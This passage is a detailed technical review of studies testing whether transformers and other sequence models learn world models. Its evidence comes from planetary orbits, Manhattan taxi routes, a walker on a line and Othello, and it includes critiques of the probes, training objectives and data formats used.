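1. Choose a world model to test for, which means a rule that assigns a state to every input.
2. Make many small datasets in which the label of each input depends only on its state. For the orbits there were 100 datasets, each with 100 labeled points from different sequences. Every label was a weighted sum of the six numbers in the state, with new weights for each dataset.
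3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained network on each dataset.
4. Run all the copies on the same new inputs.
5. For each pair of inputs, calculate how similar the copies' outputs for the two inputs are.
6. Repeat the exercise with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

The probe measures whether a copy gives similar outputs for inputs with similar states, whichever function the copy has learned. Many functions fit a hundred labels, so there is no single correct extrapolation to compare the outputs against.

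The measure of similarity in the fifth step is extrapolative predictability. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ it is

I(x₁, x₂) = −min over h of the average of ℓ( h(m(x₁)), m(x₂) )

where m(x) is a fine-tuned copy's output for x, the average runs over all the copies, and ℓ is a penalty for mismatches. The function h converts one output into a guess about the other, and the tester decides which conversions to allow. For the orbits, the researchers allowed no conversion and used the squared difference as the penalty. The formula then reduces to minus the average squared difference between the two outputs. It is zero if every copy gives both inputs the same output, and it gets more negative as the outputs diverge.

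Suppose there are only four copies and three inputs. A and B have nearly the same state, and C has a very different one:

| Copy | Output for A | Output for B | Output for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The outputs for A and B always differ by 0.1, so their extrapolative predictability is −0.01. For A and C it is −(0.49 + 1.44 + 1.21 + 1.00)/4, or −1.035. These copies behave as they should. A single copy couldn't show this, because two very different states can get similar labels in one dataset by chance.

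The probe needs an oracle because there is no absolute standard for how similar two outputs should be. As the oracle, the researchers fitted either a linear function or a very small neural network to the same labels, using the true state as input, and got similar results with both. They then sorted pairs of inputs into 20 groups by the oracle's extrapolative predictability and calculated the transformer's average for each group.

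The result is a calibration plot with the oracle's value on the horizontal axis and the transformer's on the vertical axis. If the transformer extrapolates as the oracle does, all the points lie on the 45-degree line. If the points form a horizontal line, the similarity of the transformer's outputs is unrelated to the similarity of the states. For a world with finitely many states and yes-or-no labels, the plot reduces to two numbers, one for pairs in the same state and one for pairs in different states. The researchers used these two numbers for the walker on a line and for Othello.

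The orbit transformer's points were far from the 45-degree line. Its copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones, even though the labels were weighted sums, which are among the simplest functions of the state. For each dataset, the researchers had drawn 50 random sets of weights and kept the set that best preserved the distances between states, so that nearby states would get nearby labels.

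### Predicting the force on a planet

The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on a planet, including its direction, because failure on arbitrary weighted sums doesn't show how far a network is from Newton's theory in particular.

The researchers used the eight planets of our solar system, with one sequence for each. They provided the true force at a random 1% of the points in each sequence, or about ten points per planet at most. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence had length 1. They then fine-tuned the transformer for 10,000 steps, kept the version with the lowest error on held-out points, and used it to predict the force everywhere else on the orbits.

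The predicted arrows were inaccurate. The oracle for this test averaged the forces at the two labeled points whose states were closest to the new one, and its arrows were close to the true ones. So ten points per planet were enough for a method that used the state.

Scaling makes the task easier than it may sound. On a single orbit the masses are constant, so dividing by the largest force leaves

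F / F_max = (r_min / r)²

where r is the current distance from the sun and r_min is the shortest distance in the sequence. The Earth's orbit is nearly circular, so its scaled force stays between about 0.94 and 1. Even for Mercury, which has the most elongated orbit of the eight, it doesn't fall below about 0.43. *The Observer Effect in World Models* reconstructs the fine-tuning data and finds that the forces do cluster near 1.

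For most planets, an arrow of length 1 pointing at the sun is almost the right answer. A network could pass this test without representing that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so success would have been weak evidence that it had learned Newtonian mechanics. The network's failure is more surprising, because the direction to the sun depends only on the planet's current position, which is in the input.

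### Five samples, five formulas

The researchers also tested whether the forces the transformer predicted followed any recognizable law. They simulated 10,000 single-planet systems and fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force, this time without scaling it. They trained on 9,000 of the systems and tested on the other 1,000.

They made the test easier by giving the transformer the true force at two random moments in each test system and by testing it only on the 5,000 moments whose states were closest to states in the training data.

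They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The program could use the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r. It could combine them by addition and multiplication, and apply sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. The researchers ran it on five random samples of 1,000 predictions, which they call galaxies:

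| Sample | Formula fitted to the transformer's predictions |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Each formula gives the force up to a constant factor. None resembles the true law, and three of the five don't contain the distance. When the researchers applied the same program to the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

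Vafa and colleagues probably read too much into the formulas when they conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. All five samples come from the same fine-tuned network and the same set of test systems. The formulas look like what a search for formulas returns when no short one fits. If masses are in units of the sun's mass, m₁ is never above 0.001, so the second formula is practically a constant, 0.54. In the fourth formula, changing the mass of a typical planet by a hundredth of a percent takes the sine through more than a full cycle. A program that fits formulas like these to poor predictions will easily find a different one in each sample.

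The oracle's success shows that the search can find the right law when the predictions are good. It doesn't show that the search would return a consistent formula for a network that always followed one complicated rule. The experiment is good evidence that the network's force predictions don't follow Newton's law, and weaker evidence that they follow many different laws.

The wide range of forces may also have worsened the transformer's performance. Given the ranges of masses and distances, the strongest force could be about two billion times the weakest. Fine-tuning minimized the squared error, which depends almost entirely on the strongest forces, so the network could be wrong by a large factor on most planets without raising the error much. The oracle didn't have this problem, because it averaged the forces at the two nearest labeled states.

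The researchers have given different accounts of what their results mean. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says the study tested whether such models have developed world models "so far", not whether they could. But the plain-language summary that Vafa and colleagues wrote for the conference calls such models "not capable of making the transition humans are capable of making". The experiment supports the first, more modest description, since it tested one kind of network trained in one way.

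### Does the path reveal the planet's mass?

There is a serious objection to using forces as the test. By Newton's second law, a planet's mass times its acceleration a equals the force on it:

m₁ × a = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The planet's mass appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

a = G × m₂ / r²

A planet's path therefore contains almost no information about its mass. If Jupiter took the Earth's place, it would follow almost exactly the same orbit, although the sun would pull on it 318 times as hard. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics perfectly from the planets' positions could calculate every acceleration but could not distinguish these two forces.

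The star's mass is different, because anyone who knows the orbit's size and period can calculate it. With distances in AU and times in years, the mass is the cube of the orbit's size divided by the square of the period.

Astronomers usually determine a planet's mass from the motion of its moons or from its pull on other bodies. The simulated systems had no moons and left out the planets' pull on each other. A heavy planet also makes its star wobble, but Jupiter moves the sun by only about 0.005 AU, a third of a bin. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a network trained on richer data, 30 years of motion of the real sun, planets and large moons, from which the researchers recovered both Newton's law of gravitation and the masses of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues point out that this network had another advantage, because Newton's laws of motion were built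 into its design.

Several features of the orbit study answer the objection, at least in part.

The objection doesn't apply to the scaled forces. Dividing each force by the largest force on the same orbit cancels both masses, so the transformer didn't have to infer an unknown mass to predict the arrows. The objection probably doesn't apply to the weighted sums in the inductive bias probe either. A planet's mass is at most 0.001 in units of the sun's mass, so unless the researchers rescaled it, the mass had almost no effect on the labels.

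The unscaled forces can be calculated because each test system has two labeled moments. The masses don't change along an orbit, so a single labeled force is enough to calculate all the others. For example, if the force is 8 units when the planet is 2 AU from the star, then force times distance squared is 32, and the force at 4 AU must be 2 units. The researchers also ran the inductive bias probe with two labeled points in every test sequence, so that the network could pick up quantities that stay constant along an orbit.

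But the labeled forces were in the fine-tuning data, not in the input at test time. To use them, the network had to store a constant for each of the 1,000 test systems in its weights and then recognize the system from its path. Newton's law doesn't help with that. Fine-tuning went through the data about 64 times, so the network had time to memorize the constants, but this is still a much harder task than the oracle's, because the oracle received the planet's mass directly.

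A better reply to the objection is that a missing mass should lead to a specific error. A network that had learned everything except the planet's mass, m₁, would predict best by using an average mass. Its predicted forces would then be proportional to m₂/r², and symbolic regression should find that formula or something close to it. Instead, it found three formulas without r, which the missing mass can't explain.

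The researchers also tried a world in which the masses do affect the paths. They trained a new transformer on 10 million systems of two bodies with similar masses, between 0.0001 and 0.01 times the sun's. Both bodies move noticeably around their common center of mass, and the heavier one stays closer to it. Suppose they are 1 AU apart, at 0.25 and 0.75 AU from the center, and orbit every 10 years. Their total mass is then 1³/10², or 0.01, times the sun's, and the body closer to the center has three quarters of it. A sequence that includes both bodies' positions therefore contains enough information to work out both masses.

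The new transformer did no better. Even with two labeled points per sequence, its results on the inductive bias probe were far from the 45-degree line, and symbolic regression gave

F ∝ m₁ / exp(r)

Vafa and colleagues call this formula nonsensical too, but it is closer to the truth than the other five. Its force increases with one of the masses and decreases with distance. However, it omits the second mass, and its force decreases much too fast at long range. From 10 to 20 AU, the true force falls to a quarter of its value, while the formula's falls to less than a twenty-thousandth.

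This variant only partly answers the objection. The researchers changed the masses but kept the other settings, and light bodies orbit slowly. Two bodies 21 AU apart with a total mass of 0.01 suns take about 960 years to orbit each other once. A sequence of 1,000 weekly observations covers 19 years, during which gravity bends each body's path by little more than one bin. The total mass would therefore be hard to estimate from many of the weekly sequences. The sequences with six months between observations are long enough to reveal it.

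The missing mass therefore makes the test of unscaled forces less fair, but it can't explain the inaccurate force arrows for the planets of our own solar system. A fairer oracle for the unscaled forces would receive only what can be inferred from a planet's path: its position, its velocity and the mass of its star. All the oracles in the study also received the planet's mass, so the comparison can't separate what the transformer failed to learn from what its data didn't contain.

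## How data format, context length and training objective change what is learned

The poor force predictions in the orbit study came from one network trained in one way, so they may reflect its training more than sequence models in general. Liu and colleagues argue this, and blame how the original researchers turned coordinates into tokens and how many earlier positions the network could attend to. Other researchers have trained networks on the Manhattan routes with new objectives, and some of these networks handle detours much better.

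### Coordinates as unrelated tokens

A transformer starts with a list of random numbers for each token, called its embedding, and training adjusts these lists. The orbit transformer had 7,000 bins for each coordinate, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. Two neighboring bins started out as unrelated as two bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network had to learn from its data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. If researchers feed in the coordinate itself as a number, the input contains this information from the start.

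Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the embeddings of the released orbit model to predict each bin's coordinate. R² was about 0.86 for both x and y. Because the bins are spread evenly over 100 AU, that still leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. When they used the embeddings to redraw a circular orbit, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle.

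They call the poor map a "deal breaker" for a Newtonian model, because the force depends on the distance to the sun, and a network can't compute that distance without accurate coordinates. This seems too strong. As they acknowledge, the embeddings might encode the coordinates nonlinearly. The network must recover the coordinates somehow, since its predictions are typically off by only half a bin. In a replication described in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, the frozen network's activations also varied with the strength of the force.

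To find out when a good map emerges, Liu and colleagues used a simpler world in which a point swings back and forth along a line. They trained small transformers with V bins and D training tokens, varying V from 64 to 1,024 and D from 6,400 to 102,400. The results closely fitted the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

The left side is the share of the variation in the true coordinate that the probe misses. Doubling the number of bins multiplies it by 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by 2.2. More bins mean fewer examples of each bin, so a network with more bins needs more data to put them in order. The formula gives these values:

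| Bins | Training tokens | Variation the probe misses |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6,400 | 1.4% |
| 128 | 102,400 | 0.06% |
| 1,024 | 6,400 | 22% |
| 1,024 | 102,400 | 0.9% |

The formula can't explain the original orbit model, though. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts that the probe would leave about a ten-millionth of the variation unexplained, but the probe left 14% unexplained. When Liu and colleagues trained networks with 7,000 bins on up to 100 million tokens, improvement slowed markedly as they added data. Longer embeddings hardly helped.

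Cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map, but bins that coarse would be of little use for predicting orbits. Over a range of 100 AU, each bin would be about 0.8 AU wide, so the Earth's whole orbit would span only three or four of them.

### Noise in the training sequences

Continuous coordinates avoid the problem of the map, but Vafa and colleagues had tried them and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues think this is because small errors grow when the network continues an orbit. Each predicted position is added to the sequence used to predict the next, so an error in one prediction becomes an error in the input to the next. In ordinary training, all the input positions are correct, so the network isn't trained to recover from such errors.

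In one test, the researchers gave a network 50 true positions of a planet and let it generate 50 more. The planet often ended up in the sun or flew off into space. Bins limit these failures, because rounding to a bin removes small errors and no bin lies outside the permitted range.

The remedy was to add random errors to the input positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target. The loss at each step is

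‖ rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀) ‖²

where f is the network, rᵢ is the true position at step i, εᵢ is random noise and σ sets its size. This trains the network to continue an orbit correctly even when the recorded points are slightly off, as they will be when it has generated them itself.

Noise with σ = 0.1 gave the best results. That is a lot of noise, since half the length of an orbit in these data was between 0.5 and 2. With less noise, errors still built up, and with more, the network couldn't identify the orbit.

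With the best level of noise, networks with continuous coordinates were more accurate than networks with the best number of bins, whatever the size of the training set. Without noise, the continuous networks could be less accurate when the training set was large, which would explain what Vafa and colleagues found. But Liu and colleagues tuned the noise only for the continuous networks, so the comparison doesn't show whether noise would also have helped the binned ones.

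### Two positions or a hundred

With continuous coordinates, noise and a context of 100 positions, the network predicted orbits well but did not learn a Newtonian model. It learned one only when the context was much shorter.

Predicting a planet's motion with Newton's theory requires only its current position and velocity, and two recent positions provide both. For example, consider a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 around a star at (0, 0). In units where GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass, is 1, the planet's speed is also 1. Observations are 0.2 time units apart. The planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.98007, −0.19867) one observation ago.

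1. With no force, the planet would repeat its last displacement of (−0.98007 + 1, 0.19867), or (0.01993, 0.19867), and arrive at (1.01993, 0.19867).
2. The star pulls the planet to the left with an acceleration of GM/r² = 1. Over one step this shifts the planet by the acceleration times the square of the time step, or 1 × 0.2² = 0.04.
3. The predicted position is therefore (0.97993, 0.19867).

The true position is (0.98007, 0.19867), so the prediction is off by only 0.00013, and it doesn't need any earlier positions. A straight line would have been off by 0.04, about 300 times as much.

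Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simulated orbits with contexts of different lengths and fitted linear probes to their activations. Some probes predicted the strength and direction of the force. Others predicted the shape of the ellipse: half its length, half its width, and a vector that points toward the planet's closest approach to the star and whose length gives the ellipse's elongation. These were the best fits from any layer:

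| Positions in the context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 still explains most of the variance, but the typical error is 32% of the quantity's standard deviation, compared with 3% for an R² of 0.999. Contexts of intermediate length gave results in between.

The researchers didn't edit the activations, so the probes can't show that the networks use these quantities to predict. The two-position network probably doesn't just carry out the calculation above. A time step of 0.2 is short for a circle of radius 1 but long for the tightest and most elongated orbits in the data. On those orbits, the planet passes the star at a distance of 0.1, where the pull is 100 times as strong as at a distance of 1. At that point, the calculation would miss the next position by more than 3 units on an orbit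 only 1 unit long. A network that predicted these orbits well would need a more elaborate method.

The data were also simpler than those in the original study. Every star had the same mass, there was only one planet, and the time between observations never changed. In the original data, the star's mass varied, and it can't be calculated from two positions. It takes a third, because the bend in the path gives the acceleration, which gives the mass. A context of two positions would therefore have been too short for the original task. Half of the original sequences also had six months between observations, far too long for a step like the one above. So the experiment is good evidence that context length affects which quantities a transformer encodes, but it doesn't show that a shorter context would have fixed the original model.

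### Fitting ellipses as a world model

The Keplerian network, with its long context, was better at predicting positions many steps ahead. Liu and colleagues explain that a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them.

In the circular orbit, if each of the last two positions is off by 0.01, the velocity calculated from them will typically be off by 0.07, or 7%. A planet moving 7% too fast would follow a larger orbit that takes 27% longer to complete. After 50 steps, the predicted planet would be about a third of an orbit behind the real one. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out most of these errors.

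Such a network is hard to call incoherent. When the star's mass is fixed, the planet's position and velocity can be calculated from the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel, and vice versa. A network that always finds the right ellipse will therefore treat two histories alike exactly when they lead to the same state. Liu and colleagues call it a coherent Keplerian world model, but they also write in their conclusion that such a model is effectively memorizing the training distribution. The second description seems inaccurate, because the network can fit ellipses it has never seen.

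The two networks should make different predictions if a passing object pushes the planet off its orbit. A network that uses the last two positions could predict accurately again as soon as it had two observations from after the push. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would combine points from two different orbits, and its predictions would be poor until most of the old points had dropped out of its context. It would also make different predictions for two planets with the same position and velocity if only one of them had been pushed. So the Keplerian network may be coherent on undisturbed orbits but incoherent on a wider set of histories, much as a model trained on shortest taxi routes doesn't have to learn what to do after a wrong turn.

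Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but they report no test on disturbed orbits.

### Building in the laws of motion

Limiting the context to two positions builds in the physical assumption that the past matters only through the current position and velocity. Liu and colleagues stress in the conference abstract that such assumptions can be simple and general, but add that the correct model is "impossible to learn" without them. Their experiments support the weaker claim that several networks without these assumptions failed to learn it.

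The network in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, from which researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation, had far more physics built in. Its data gave the positions of 31 bodies every 30 minutes. One part of the network took the displacement between two bodies and produced a force. The design made the forces between the two bodies equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. The network then added up the forces on each body and divided the total by an adjustable number for that body to get its acceleration. This is Newton's second law, so the adjustable number plays the role of mass. The network had to learn only how the force depends on distance and what the masses are.

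The researchers also trained on relative errors, so that small accelerations counted as much as large ones. The orbit study's test of unscaled forces did not include this safeguard.

Even with this help, the network didn't reproduce Newtonian mechanics exactly. Its estimates of the masses were off by 9% on average, and its predicted orbits drifted away from the true ones after several months. Symbolic regression then found Newton's formula in the forces that the network computed. The formula predicted the orbits better than the network did, and when the researchers used it to estimate the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The final accuracy therefore came partly from the search's preference for short formulas. The largest errors in mass were for bodies that hardly affect any others, as expected, because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration.

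The researchers say they could recover the law only because of these built-in assumptions. That makes the method less useful where nobody knows the equivalent of Newton's laws of motion.

### Training a transformer to predict its next state

It is less clear which assumptions to build into a model of taxi routes or text. Teoh and colleagues propose the more general assumption that the current state and the next token should be enough to determine the next state. Ordinary training doesn't encourage a transformer to work this way.

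Their method, next-latent prediction, adds a small second network during training. Call the activations in the transformer's last layer after t tokens hₜ. The small network receives hₜ and the next token, and has to predict hₜ₊₁. It has no access to the earlier tokens, so anything it needs to know about them must be in hₜ. The training loss has three parts:

- the usual cross-entropy loss for the next token
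- a penalty for the difference between the predicted hₜ₊₁ and the actual one
- a penalty for the difference between the next-token probabilities that the two versions of hₜ₊₁ give

The small network can also use its own prediction of hₜ₊₁ to predict hₜ₊₂, and so on. In the Manhattan experiment, the researchers penalized errors in predictions up to eight steps ahead. After training, the small network is discarded and the transformer runs as usual.

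The walker on the five-position line shows why this should help. Positions 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, so a transformer could have the same last-layer activations at both and still predict the next move perfectly. But "left" takes the walker from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 2, and the legal moves at 1 and 2 differ. If the activations at 2 and 3 were the same, the small network would have to predict two different results from the same input. The transformer can avoid the penalty only by giving positions 2 and 3 different activations.

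Teoh and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that hₜ always gives the correct probabilities for the next token, and that hₜ and the next token always give the correct hₜ₊₁. Then hₜ is a belief state, which means it contains everything the past says about the future. The proof works backward from the end of the sequence:

1. Just before the last token, only one token remains, and the activations give its probabilities correctly by assumption. They are therefore a belief state.
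2. Now suppose that hₜ₊₁ is a belief state. From hₜ you can get the probability of each possible next token, and for each of these tokens you can get hₜ₊₁, which contains everything about the rest of the sequence. So hₜ also contains everything about the future, and is a belief state too.
3. Repeating the second step covers every position back to the start.

The theorem assumes that both kinds of prediction are perfect, but a trained network's predictions are only approximate. The theorem about exact next-token prediction has the same weakness.

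The theorem also doesn't guarantee a compact representation, despite the word "compact" in the paper's title. It ensures that the activations separate histories with different futures, but not that they merge histories with the same future. A network whose activations stored the entire history would satisfy both conditions, because adding the next token to a stored history gives the next stored history. Any pressure to merge histories has to come from elsewhere, such as the limited size of the activations and of the small network.

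The small network may learn some of what the transformer fails to learn. Teoh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to track five objects as 12 moves rearranged them, then tested the transformers on sequences of 36 moves. The transformers failed on the longer sequences, with or without the new objective. But the small network, which the method normally discards, was right more than 95% of the time when it started from the transformer's activations after the first token and then updated the state by itself. It had learned a transition rule that worked well beyond the training length.

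### The new objective on Manhattan routes

Teoh and colleagues trained four 48-layer transformers on the random walks from the Manhattan study. They made six passes through the data because they found that one pass, as in the original study, wasn't enough for performance to level off. They compared ordinary training, next-latent training and two methods that predict several tokens ahead. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts each of the next few tokens separately from its current activations. In joint multi-token prediction, it is also given the tokens between its current position and the token it is predicting.

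All four scored 100% on the next-token test, but they differed on other measures:

| Training objective | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next-latent | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Next-latent training did best or tied for best on every measure. The map the researchers reconstructed from its routes still had a few false streets, most of them short.

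Models trained with multi-token prediction handled detours just as well without any gain in compression. Models trained with joint multi-token prediction had half the compression score of those given ordinary training but handled detours slightly better. In the original study, models with better compression scores also handled detours better, which the researchers took as support for their measures. These results weaken that support, because a model can apparently get better at handling detours while remaining just as inconsistent about routes that lead to the same place.

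The ordinary transformer scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for the original random-walk model, but the extra training may not be the reason. The new networks had a different shape, and Teoh and colleagues tested them only on trips with a shortest route of up to 50 turns, while the original tests allowed up to 100. Compression falls steeply as the destination gets farther away, so the shorter trips alone would raise the score.

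Beckmann and colleagues compared ordinary and next-latent training on networks of the same shape, using the original tests. The advantage of the new objective was much smaller:

| Measure | Next token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Valid routes with 75% adversarial detours | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Probe for where a turn leads | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Steering test for where a turn leads | 39.7% | 17.5% |

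In these tests, the ordinary network's compression score nearly matched that of the original random-walk model (0.524), which suggests that the higher score in the earlier comparison came mainly from the shorter trips.

The last two rows concern the streets. The probe uses the activations to predict which intersection each turn would lead to, and next-latent training helped a lot. That makes sense, because the objective trains the network to produce activations that can be used to predict the next state. In the steering test, the researchers inserted the encoding of an intersection into the activations, fed in a turn, and checked whether the encoding of the correct next intersection was among the five that grew most. The next-latent network did worse on this test, so it isn't clear that the network makes more use of its better street encoding when it updates the taxi's position.

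### Shortcuts from predicting several tokens

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, from April 2026, examines why multi-token prediction has mixed effects. It argues that predicting further ahead makes the activations for histories that share a future more similar. This is useful when the histories lead to the same state, but it can also make different states harder to distinguish when they share only a later step.

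The researchers illustrate this with a very simple linear model trained on two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. When the model predicted one step at a time, it learned only the steps in the data. When it also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurred in the data. Since C and D both lead to E, moving to either one helped the model predict E from A.

The same thing happened, on a small scale, in transformers trained on an artificial street network with 100 intersections. Legal moves received 99.8% of the probability on average with ordinary training and 98.9% with prediction four tokens ahead. If a program drew every move at random from these probabilities, about 94% of 30-move routes would be legal with ordinary training, but only 72% with four-token prediction.

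To discourage the shortcuts, the researchers trained the network to make its internal prediction for a later step match the activations it had when it reached that step. Those activations depend on the true moves in between, so they contain information about the path as well as its end. The researchers also tied each prediction to the embedding of the correct token. This raised the share of probability on legal moves to 99.4%, which was still lower than with ordinary training.

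They then tested these methods on the Manhattan shortest-path data, with 30 passes through the training set:

| Training objective | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 69.2% |
| Next 8 tokens | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 71.6% |
| Next 8 tokens, matched to later activations | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 73.3% |

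The full method improves compression and detour results by only about twice the standard error each. The drop in distinction precision is clearer, although even a perfect predictor of shortest paths would score below 1 on that measure.

The detour figures overstate how well the networks recover from detours, because about 68% of these rides contain no detour, as in the original test. If nearly all the rides without a detour succeed, the best network recovered in only about one in six rides with a detour, compared with about one in twenty under ordinary training.

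### What a new objective leaves unchanged

In comparisons by Beckmann and colleagues, the training routes mattered much more than the objective. Every model trained on random walks scored above 0.5 on compression and completed at least 63% of rides with 75% adversarial detours, while those trained on shortest or noisy shortest paths scored about 0.1 or less and completed almost none. Changing the objective raised compression by only 0.03. No objective can penalize a model for mishandling wrong turns that never occur in its training routes.

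A better objective can also make ordinary prediction slightly worse. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 10.52 with ordinary training and 10.83 or 10.88 with next-latent training, depending on how many steps ahead the small network predicted. The average score on a set of multiple-choice tests and similar tasks hardly changed. It was 58.8% with ordinary training and between 58.8% and 59.2% with next-latent training.

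Beckmann and colleagues also suggest changing the random walks. The model makes many of its errors on rides that are still far from the destination after 60 turns, so training on more of these rides might reduce those errors without changing the objective.

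## What models learn instead of the state, and how they do on new tasks

A network that confuses states can still predict a legal next move nearly every time, so it must have learned something useful. Researchers have tried to find out what it learned by fine-tuning networks on arbitrary labels to see which inputs they treat alike, and by analyzing networks neuron by neuron.

### Respecting and distinguishing states

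For worlds with finitely many states and yes-or-no labels, Vafa and colleagues reduced the inductive bias probe from their orbit study to two scores. Write m(x) for the answer that a fine-tuned copy of the network gives to input x:

- The respecting score is the probability that m(x₁) = m(x₂) when x₁ and x₂ lead to the same state.
- The distinguishing score is one minus the probability that m(x₁) = m(x₂) when x₁ and x₂ lead to different states.

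Both scores are averages over many pairs of inputs and 100 fine-tuned copies, each trained on 100 labels. A coin toss decides each state's label, so even a perfect copy gives two different states the same label half the time. The researchers therefore rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 means no information.

A copy that always answers "yes" gets 1 for respecting and 0 for distinguishing, and a copy that answers at random gets the reverse. A high distinguishing score therefore means little without a high respecting score.

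The researchers tested five types of network. The RNN and the LSTM are recurrent networks, and Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also carry a running summary of the sequence. In each cell, the first number is for a network that started from random weights and the second is for one that first learned to predict the next token:

| Network | Line, respecting | Line, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
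|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the five-position line, 100 labels provide about 20 examples of each position, which should be enough for a network that tracks the position. The transformer still scored only 0.48 for respecting. If the score rescales agreement linearly, the transformer's copies agreed on 74% of pairs of walks to the same position, compared with 50% by chance. Next-token training did raise the respecting scores of all five networks on the line. Scores were higher on shorter lines, and the transformer scored lowest throughout.

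On Othello, the pretrained networks' top moves were legal at least 99.2% of the time. But next-token training lowered every distinguishing score and didn't improve the transformer's score for respecting states. Increasing the number of labels to 500 raised the transformer's distinguishing score to 0.85 but lowered its respecting score to 0.58.

Two random Othello games hardly ever reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well by checking which moves a game contains, without working out the color of any disc. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 ten-move openings that reorder the same moves and end at the same board, and tested the networks at every point along them. This precaution seems incomplete, because the openings still differ partway through in which squares are occupied. A network that tracked only the occupied squares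 could do well on both scores, which makes the low scores more surprising.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group states by their legal next moves, because next-token training rewards getting those right. To check, they computed the distinguishing score separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. On Othello, the five networks scored 0.46 to 0.55 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.61 to 0.80 for pairs with different ones. On the line, the ranges were 0.63 to 0.87 and 0.71 to 0.95. In both settings, every network scored higher for pairs with different legal moves.

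The gap fits the hypothesis but has another possible explanation. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line allow the same moves, but they are also an average of only 1.3 steps apart, compared with more than 2 for pairs with different legal moves. A network that confused neighboring positions would produce the same gap regardless of which moves were legal. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other too. Also, a network that tracked only the legal moves would score 0 on pairs that share them, and none of these networks came close to 0.

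The researchers also took a Mamba network that had learned to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned it to output the whole board. In one example, the predicted board has several discs wrong but allows exactly the same legal moves as the true board. Throughout fine-tuning, when the network got the board wrong, the board it predicted often still had the right legal moves.

It is easy to see how this can happen, since a legal move only has to trap one line of the opponent's discs. Suppose the top row, from A1 to G1, is

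empty, white, white, black, black, black, empty

and it is black's turn. Along this row, black can play A1, because the black disc on D1 closes off the two white ones. Black can't play G1, because the disc next to it is already black. The color of E1 makes no difference to either move, so a network that has E1 as white still predicts black's legal moves correctly.

But the mistake matters one turn later. If black plays A1, every disc from A1 to F1 is black, so white can't use the row to play G1. A network that still represents E1 as white will treat G1 as legal, because the black disc on F1 would be trapped between white discs on E1 and G1.

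This example shows that the legal moves can be determined without knowing the full board. It doesn't show that the network's errors fall mainly on discs that don't affect those moves, because even randomly placed errors would sometimes leave the legal moves unchanged. Comparing the network's boards with boards that have the same number of random errors would show whether they do.

### Many local rules

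Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun and two colleagues studied individual neurons in Othello-GPT and reached a different answer. In their 2024 interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, they argue that the model works out the board with many independent local rules. These rules are heuristics, meaning that they are right on common inputs but not on all inputs.

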